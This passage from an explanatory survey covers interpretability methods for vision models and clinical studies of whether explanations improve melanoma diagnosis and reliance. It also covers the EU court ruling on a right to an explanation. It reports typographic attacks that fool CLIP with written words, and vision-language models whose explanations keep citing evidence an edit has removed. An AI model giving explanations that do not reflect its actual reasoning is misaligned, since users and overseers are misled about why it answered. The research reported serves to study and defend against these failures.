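The units suggest why this works. One unit responds to piggy banks and also to dollar signs and the word "cheap". Later parts of the network receive only the unit's activation, which does not indicate whether an object or writing caused it. A poodle covered in dollar signs therefore produces some of the same activations as a piggy bank. Training encourages this overlap, because a picture with "iPod" written in it probably has a caption about iPods.

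Studying the units also led to successful predictions. Goh and colleagues found the attacks on waste containers, piggy banks and Siamese cats by looking for units that respond to particular words. They found "iPod" and "pizza" by trying short class names until some worked, so the units are a plausible but untested explanation for the apple error. A direct test would be to switch off the responsible units and check whether CLIP goes back to "apple". The choice of captions may also contribute to the error, since neither "apple" nor "iPod" describes an apple with a note on it.

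Not every concept has its own unit. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often tell when a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but its researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspect that the information is encoded as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many units' activations.

### Testing a concept that a person chooses

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, looks for such a direction. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras:

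1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector *v*.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the zebra score changes when the layer's activations move slightly in the direction of *v*.

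The rate in step 4 is called a directional derivative. If *a* stands for the activations and *h*(*a*) for the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from them, the rate is

S = ∇h(a) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which *S* is positive. For example, a layer could have two units, with *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and there could be four photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient ∇h(a) | Calculation | S |
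|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 | 1.1 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score ignores the size of the values, so photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1. If everything above the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so the score is almost always 0 or 1, even for a concept that hardly matters.

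Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They used this check to reject a result that had made dots look important for identifying zebras.

The TCAV paper also describes a test similar to the apple example. The researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written in the pictures, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the result. Fifty people shown heat maps instead of TCAV scores correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

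*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) objects that TCAV finds correlations and cannot show that a concept drives a decision. This is partly unfair, because the directional derivative measures how the score responds to a change inside the network. The weakness is that the direction may not match the concept. If most of the striped pictures show clothes, the vector may partly represent clothes. TCAV also cannot reveal a concept that nobody thought to test.

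### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the small network that M-CBM uses to discover concepts, finds directions without a list of concepts. For the activations *x* of one image patch, it computes a much longer list *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_j.

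The squared term penalizes reconstruction error, and the sum pushes most entries of *f* to zero. A learned feature is one entry *f_j* together with its direction *d_j*, the matching column of *W*_dec. Stevens and colleagues expanded each patch's activations 32-fold, into 24,576 features.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the pictures or patches that activate it most, then test the name by switching the feature off. Stevens and colleagues compute the leftover *x* − *x̂*, set *f_j* to zero, rebuild, and add the leftover back. The network then continues from

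x′ = x − f_j d_j,

so only the contribution of that feature has changed. They did this with a photograph that CLIP had classified as a blue jay. The feature most active on the wing seemed to mean "blue feathers", and when they reduced it, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In a different model, DINOv2, switching off a "sand" feature turned the sand in a beach scene into "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed. These are convincing individual cases, but the researchers picked the features by hand, and the examples do not show how often such a test succeeds.

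In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) raised each feature to a very high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. A feature that moves all the probability evenly onto *n* words scores 1/*n* on their scale. Of 12,000 features, 1,322 scored above 0.10, equivalent to fewer than ten words, and about 100 moved all the probability to a single word.

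They also ran a test close to the one missing for the apple. They added misleading words to ImageNet pictures, selected the features that became much more active, and added other features with similar directions. This gave 495 of the 49,152 features. Switching them all off raised CLIP's accuracy on three collections of typographic attacks from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Features that respond to writing therefore cause some of these errors, but many remained.

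Results for other shortcuts were weaker. On images of birds pasted onto misleading land or water backgrounds, switching off background features raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 22.4% to 24.6%. A looser rule for choosing features, which allowed some loss of accuracy in other groups, raised it to 36.6%.

### Searching a network by name

Looking through thousands of features by hand takes too long. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses CLIP to catalogue the units of another network. For each unit, the method collects the pictures that activate the unit most and crops them to the relevant part. CLIP's image encoder turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, 30 pictures per unit were enough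 for a stable average.

A user can then search the network by typing a word. The search picks the unit with the largest value of

sim(word, unit) − sim(empty caption, unit).

If the user types "watermark", a unit with similarities of 0.31 and 0.20 scores 0.11, while one with 0.33 and 0.28 scores only 0.05 because it resembles almost any caption. SemanticLens also compares every unit with lists of valid and suspect concepts, and marks those that match neither. Unexpected concepts, which TCAV misses, show up as these unmatched units.

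However, the catalogue depends on CLIP's classifications. If CLIP misclassifies an apple with a note on it as an iPod, it could also misname a unit that responds to such pictures. Averaging adds another risk, because the average for a unit that responds to both cars and cats falls somewhere between the two.

### Concepts defined in the picture

Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) avoid hidden layers altogether in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. They argue that concepts from inside a network inherit its opacity and are hard to compare across networks. Their method, DictXAI, starts with a dictionary of visual patterns *d_j* and describes a picture *x* as a sum of a few of them, choosing the amounts α_j that minimise

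½ |Σ α_j d_j − x|² + λ Σ |α_j|.

This resembles the objective of a sparse autoencoder, but it applies to pixels and is solved separately for each picture. The remainder of the picture becomes one extra pattern, so the classifier *f* still receives the exact original. An attribution method then gives each pattern a value. With occlusion, for example, the value is *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − α_j *d_j*), the drop in the score when the pattern is removed.

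The dictionary does not depend on the classifier, so the same patterns can describe two different networks. For handwritten digits, a dictionary of 800 patterns learned from the data rebuilt the pictures with a mean squared error of 0.017. A dictionary of about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches of known size and angle, had a higher error of 0.032, but its patterns are easier to describe.

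DictXAI suits concepts with a fixed appearance, such as strokes, edges or a copyright tag. It has no obvious way to represent what the Spider-Man unit responds to, because a photograph of the character and the word "spider" have almost no pixels in common.

### Whether the features are the network's own

A sparse autoencoder's features depend on its training as well as on the network. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and always appear together, with strengths of 3 and 4. Two separate features would add 3 + 4 = 7 to the sum that the objective penalises. One merged feature pointing between them would add only √(3² + 4²) = 5 and rebuild the activations equally well. Training therefore favours the merged feature, even if the network uses the two concepts separately elsewhere. An autoencoder trained on pictures that show the concepts apart could learn two features. Autoencoders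 also start from random weights, so two runs on the same data can end with different features.

CLIP's units also vary between models. Goh and colleagues say it is partly random which people get their own unit, and Trump was the only person for whom they found one in every CLIP model. Auditors who rely on a particular feature may have to start again after the model is retrained.

The names given to features are guesses, and a few matching pictures can mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana. They searched DINOv2 for an equivalent and found a feature that also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most showed lamps. Even a correct name may leave out something important, such as how strongly the feature depends on context. *Beyond Semantics* (2026)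 proposes a separate score for this dependence in CLIP features.

Sparse autoencoders also leave part of the network unexplained, partly because the penalty shrinks the values they record. For a single direction of length 1 present with strength *a*, the recorded value *f* that minimizes the objective (*a* − *f*)² + λ*f* is *a* − λ/2. With λ = 1, a strength of 4 is recorded as 3.5, and a strength of 0.4 is recorded as 0. Adding the leftover back during a test keeps the network working normally, but nobody has identified what the leftover contains.

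In one of Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders, 300 to 700 features were active on a typical image patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in the language model GPT-2. Nearly nine out of ten of the features they tested fell below their threshold for steering CLIP's output. Some of these may work only in combination, or represent something that the 5,000 words did not cover. A short list of named features can support a specific claim, such as that CLIP relied on blue feathers, but it does not describe the whole computation.

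### Models that state their reasons in words

Many multimodal language models can answer a question about a picture and explain the answer in a sentence. The explanation is easy to read, but it may be plausible without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned. Researchers can test it by changing whatever it cites and checking whether the answer changes.

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) automated this test in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. In one example, a model identifies a racket and cites its strings. An image editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, and a program checks that the change is mostly confined to the intended area. When given the same question about the new picture, the model gives the same answer and still cites the strings.

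The answer does not have to change every time. A car without headlights is still a car, so a model may keep its answer if it now cites the tyres, but it fails if it still cites the headlights. A separate language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture, and the tested model passes only if both do.

The test set has 300 pairs of pictures and questions, covering everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. Ding and colleagues applied up to two successive edits to each picture. The middle columns below cover the first edit, and the last column averages over both.

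| Model | Answer fits | Explanation fits | Both fit, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Every model gave a fitting answer more often than a fitting explanation, so some models' answers reflected the change while their explanations still cited evidence that was no longer there. Spatial questions were the hardest, and even Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 0.43 on them. These scores may not hold for the stronger models released since.

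The judging appears reasonably sound. On 100 edits, two people agreed 88% of the time, and the automatic verdict matched theirs about as often. But the score also depends on which language model extracts the cited evidence and judges the replies. When GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in that role, Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the research, found a similar effect, with scores of 0.657 and 0.584 from two judges.

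Ding and colleagues accept that passing the test does not prove an explanation faithful. It shows only that these edits exposed no inconsistency. Failing is also ambiguous, because the model's first explanation may have been faithful and the model may then have misread the edited picture. One of their experiments suggests this happens. On a set of 48 driving pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B counted vehicle axles correctly in 69.0% of cases, but in only 34.5% after an editor changed the number of axles. The question required only a number, so the drop must come from how the model read the pictures.

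## Melanoma diagnosis: what explanations do for dermatologists

An explanation can pass every faithfulness test and still be of no use to a doctor. To test whether it helps, researchers must compare doctors' diagnoses using the same AI with and without explanations. Few have done this for skin cancer. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer, only eight of which studied how people interact with the explanations. Some of the same researchers have run two experiments on distinguishing melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, from moles (nevi).

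### What the doctors saw

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that gives reasons in dermatologists' own terms. Fourteen dermatologists, who knew the correct diagnoses, marked the features that supported each diagnosis in 3,611 images, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. The classifier is a concept bottleneck that diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features pointing to it.

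Doctors saw a magnified photograph of the lesion, the diagnosis, a written list of features, and white outlines showing where the classifier had found them. A label showed whether the evidence for a feature was strong or weak. The researchers used outlines instead of coloured heat maps because the dermatologists they consulted complained that the colours hid the lesion. The outlines came from Grad-CAM, but the researchers had trained the classifier to make its Grad-CAM maps match the dermatologists' marks.

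The classifier's most common explanation for nevi was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma, because one of the fourteen dermatologists had chosen that label for most nevi. Many participants disagreed with this explanation.

### More confidence, similar accuracy

The participants, 115 doctors and one nurse, each diagnosed the same 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: without AI, with the AI's diagnosis, and with the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that they diagnosed correctly.

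| Measure | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the AI's diagnosis. The further 0.9 points with explanations could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34). Explanations made doctors agree with the AI more often. They may also have made doctors accept more of its errors, but the margin of error on that increase includes zero (−1.2 to 10.9 points).

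The doctors also rated their confidence in each diagnosis and their trust in the AI on a scale of 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. But average confidence rose only from about 7.5 to 7.8 and average trust from about 6.7 to 7.0, increases of 3% to 4%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. A doctor whose rating goes from 2 to 4 on one image (+100%) and from 4 to 2 on another (−50%) would show a 25% gain by this method, even though their average rating stays the same.

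Trust depended far more on whether the AI agreed with the doctor, averaging 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they did not. The evidence labels, meant to help doctors decide when to doubt the AI, made no difference to trust (6.95 for strong evidence and 6.96 for weak).

### The eye-tracking experiment

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, simplified the task by dropping the ratings and showing only the explanation the classifier was most confident about. They also used a better classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its test images, up from 81%. The researchers asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and later with explanations. Webcams tracked the eyes of some participants, and a more precise device tracked the others.

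| Participants | Plain AI | With explanations | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |
| 51 tracked by webcam | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| 25 tracked by the device | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |

This time the improvement is statistically significant, but it is small. Each image counts for 6.25 percentage points, so a gain of 2.8 points means that dermatologists got, on average, slightly less than half an additional image right. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The effect size (Cohen's *d*), which is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, was 0.29. The standard deviation must therefore be nearly 10 points, or about one and a half images.

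Eye tracking recorded fixations, moments when the gaze rests on one spot. When the AI gave no explanations, dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per image if they agreed with the classifier and 19.6 if they disagreed. With explanations, the figures were 16.7 and 22.7. So they looked harder at disputed cases, and explanations did not save them effort, though some of the extra fixations may be due to the added text and outlines on the screen.

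If a classifier is more accurate than the dermatologists using it, following it more often will raise their accuracy even if they never check its reasons. Better accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the dermatologists had learned to spot the classifier's mistakes. In the cases analysed for eye movements, their disagreements with the classifier fell from 109 of 753 to 95.

There is also less reason to think that the newer classifier's explanations reflect how it reached its diagnosis. The classifier in the three-phase experiment derived the diagnosis from the features, whereas the one in the eye-tracking experiment predicted both in parallel, so a doctor could read "grey patterns" next to a diagnosis that did not depend on them.

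### Order and memory

Every dermatologist in the eye-tracking experiment used the AI first without explanations and then with them, on the same images in the same order. Chanda and colleagues left at least two weeks between the sessions, with an average of three, and did not tell participants that the images were the same. They cite research showing that doctors are poor at recognising radiology images they have seen before, a finding that probably holds for images of moles too.

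This addresses the worry about memory but not about order. By the second session the dermatologists had practised the task and knew what kind of AI they were working with. They may also have been more or less careful than the first time, which the researchers acknowledge could have shifted the results in either direction. The whole effect is half an image per person, so a small practice effect would be enough to produce it. Starting half of the dermatologists with explanations would have dealt with this, as would a comparison group that used plain AI twice. The three-phase experiment has the same weakness.

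Both experiments also differ from a clinic, where most lesions are harmless and doctors know the patient's history.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

Trust is the user's attitude toward the system, trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as how often it is right, and reliance is what the user does with its advice. Trust ratings and agreement rates cannot show whether reliance is appropriate because they do not separate correct advice from incorrect advice.

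Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and that explanations change the doctors' answers as follows.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors right when the AI is right (80 cases) | 72 | 76 |
| Doctors right when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 10 | 6 |
| Doctors right in total | 82 | 82 |
| Doctors agree with the AI | 82 | 90 |

Because there are only two possible diagnoses, a doctor and an AI that are both wrong have given the same diagnosis. Agreement therefore rises from 82 (72 + 10) to 90 (76 + 14). The doctors are no more accurate, because they reject four fewer correct diagnoses but accept four more incorrect ones. A hospital that measured agreement or trust would still call the explanations a success. If the four new errors are missed melanomas and the four avoided errors are needless mole removals, patients are worse off.

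The total stays the same only because of how good this AI is. The doctors follow correct advice 95% of the time instead of 90%, and incorrect advice 70% of the time instead of 50%. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, their accuracy changes by

0.05*a* − 0.20(1 − *a*),

which is zero at *a* = 0.8. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same behaviour raises accuracy by 2.5 points. With one that is right 60% of the time, it lowers accuracy by 5 points. Two experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions about explanations although their participants behaved identically.

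Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten of them used a pair of measures for which people have to answer once before they see the AI's advice:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

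These measures exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, which a simple agreement rate would count as reliance. They cannot be calculated for the eye-tracking experiment because the dermatologists saw each image together with the AI's diagnosis.

Many studies of explanations in medicine still measure only attitudes. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, ten radiologists staged lung cancers with a simulated AI. All three kinds of explanation made them more willing to adopt it, but this does not show that the explanations improved staging.

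Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared people's trust in an AI with its performance. They showed 418 members of the British public 15 skin lesions each, with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a heat map. People barely distinguished between their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and their ratings did not match the AI's performance any better as they saw more cases. Only one of the five introductions they tried reliably affected this match, and only for ratings of individual cases. It warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction.

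### Results from other tasks

People often accept an AI's mistakes even when it gives no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

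Explanations often make people more likely to follow a model's predictions, whether correct or incorrect, when they should help people follow only the correct ones. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones. The explanations did not improve accuracy, and persuasive ones made people take longer to decide.

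Two results from medicine are weaker evidence against explanations than they seem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to reveal the bias, but the drop combines their effect with that of the biased predictions, so it doesn't show that the explanations themselves did harm. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses. That figure covers all the types of explanation they tested and isn't compared with trust in unexplained diagnoses, so it doesn't show what the explanations contributed.

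Other experiments found that explanations helped. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 people recruited online classified written radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with ones based on prototypes. It also cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians but not experts.

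According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that explanations based on features or rules often help people no more than the AI's prediction alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. People find it particularly hard to improve on an AI that is already better than they are, as it was in the melanoma experiments.

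### The cost of checking

One account of these mixed results is that checking advice takes effort, and people do it when they think an error would be worse than the effort. Raees and Papangelis give the example that people have good reason to check an AI-written email to their boss, but not an AI's judgment of a tweet's mood. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. If checking the explanation is as much work as solving the problem, most people will take the explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and accept its advice unchecked.

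Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fit this account fairly well. In one, 27 people solved visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation left their accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made them more confident. Explanations also did not improve accuracy in a larger experiment with similar puzzles.

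Explanations from a language model did help with logic questions posed in words. Each group had 20 people, and the AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| Support for logic questions | Agreed when the AI was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
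| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI explanations improved both kinds of reliance at once, which is rare. They probably helped because a reader can compare a written argument with the question sentence by sentence, whereas checking a verbal account of a visual pattern means working through the pattern again. However, the groups were small, and even the best one accepted more than half of the AI's errors.

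Dermatologists can partly check the melanoma explanations. They can quickly see whether an outlined area contains grey patterns, which a heat map does not allow. But finding these patterns does not settle the diagnosis, and the explanations do not outline features that the classifier missed.

Checking should also take less effort for people who know the vocabulary. In the three-phase experiment, the doctors most involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained most from explanations, while accuracy fell most among those who rarely practised it. The eye-tracking experiment found no such link, but it measured years of experience instead of familiarity with dermoscopy. The study by Gaube and colleagues suggests the reverse of the three-phase result, so it is too early to say who benefits most.

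### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI assistant's explanation help people judge whether sentences written by another AI are accurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of participants saw different parts of this output. The results below are for 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure.

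| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

The quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the assistant was right but misled people when it was wrong, much as the explanations did in the example of 100 cases.

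The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when the pool of participants had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, showing everything, including the assistant's confidence, made people less accurate. Lay people learning to check facts have more room to improve than dermatologists, but a change this large is reason for caution about any experiment that always tests explanations last.

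A melanoma system designed this way would outline the features and leave the diagnosis to the doctor. Neither of the two melanoma experiments included such a system.

### Confidence figures

In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 90.2% rated information about an AI tool's limitations as essential or highly important for trusting it. But telling people how sure the AI is has not clearly helped them use it well in the research cited here. The evidence labels in the three-phase experiment left trust unchanged, and Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures with no effect on appropriate reliance. In the larger visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation, but the differences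 between the groups were not statistically significant.

Confidence figures can be more useful for deciding who should judge a case. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and otherwise used the majority vote of several people. Accuracy rose from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw quotations. This method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) tried it on a wider range of questions and gained only 0.4 points, because the model was about equally confident in its right and wrong answers.

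### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which gives them something to compare it with. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing" and getting a second opinion among the measures that improved appropriate reliance. But people tend to stick to their first answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets, including the one from the three-phase melanoma experiment. People adopted correct AI advice that differed from their own judgement only 34% of the time, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when the advice was wrong.

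Berger and colleagues propose not showing anyone the AI's advice. A doctor and the AI judge the case separately, and a second doctor breaks the tie if they disagree. If each doctor is right with probability *p*, the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*pq*.

The terms cover the cases where the doctor and the AI are both right, only the doctor is right, and only the AI is right. With *p* = 0.66 and *q* = 0.81, roughly the figures from the three-phase experiment, the formula gives 0.80. On the melanoma data, the method was about 3 points more accurate than AI advice, while explanations brought no improvement. The formula predicts a larger gain than this, probably because the images that mislead one doctor tend to mislead the other doctor and the AI as well.

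Across the datasets, the method beat explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. These results were recalculated from existing answers, not measured in a trial in a clinic. The method needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When the AI is wrong, the method does about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because the tiebreaker often makes the same mistake. It came out ahead because the AI was right 77% of the time.

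## A refused phone contract: the legal right to an explanation

A dermatologist can overrule an AI's diagnosis, but someone a company rejects because of an automated score can only object. To do so, they need to know how the score was produced. In a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, set out what companies must explain to such people.

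### Two ratings for one customer

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice in 2025, began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit ratings. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

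Dun & Bradstreet had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let her understand how the company had reached the score. The judgment became final. Dun & Bradstreet supplied nothing new, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough. CK went to court again.

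The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what the company must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert's list included:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

Before the Court of Justice rules, one of its advocates general may give an independent opinion. Richard de la Tour's (2024) opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the expert also wanted at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised, that the company had scored with the same rule at about the same time. With these, CK could have checked the company's account against other people's results.

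There was good reason to check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the rating behind the refusal implied that she could not afford €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of the first rating would not have helped her understand the second.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and demand that a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request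 "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, not in either article. The recital is part of the introductory text, which helps courts interpret the law but does not bind anyone. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2016 that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, pointing out that legislators had removed it from the binding articles. Goodman and Flaxman (2017) asserted that the right did exist. Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that the right would help much even if it existed, because it would cover few decisions and people harmed by a decision usually want action more than an explanation.

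In credit scoring, too, agencies and lenders could each avoid responsibility. The agency could say that it only calculated the score and the lender decided, while the lender could say that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the score itself counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. CK could therefore demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet as well as from the phone operator.

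### What the company must explain

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. It reasoned that the article is meant to help people contest decisions, which they can't do effectively if they don't understand the reasons for them. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result.

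Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, because most people could not follow either. But a company cannot refuse an explanation on the grounds that its system is complicated. CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used and how it used them, the latter according to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Under the judgment, the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

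The expert's list would have let CK recalculate her score, while the Court of Justice mainly wanted her to understand it. Richard de la Tour had tried to provide for both. In his opinion, companies need not disclose their algorithms, but they should describe the criteria and their weights, and the person should be able to verify that these led to the result.

Arthur Cox writes that the court affirmed this opinion, and it did affirm most of it, but the ruling does not repeat the verification test. The court said that CK can check her input data under a different part of Article 15, and that Dun & Bradstreet must explain why its two ratings differed. The words "actually applied" still require the explanation to be true, but they give CK few ways to find out whether it is.

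### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests on both sides have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

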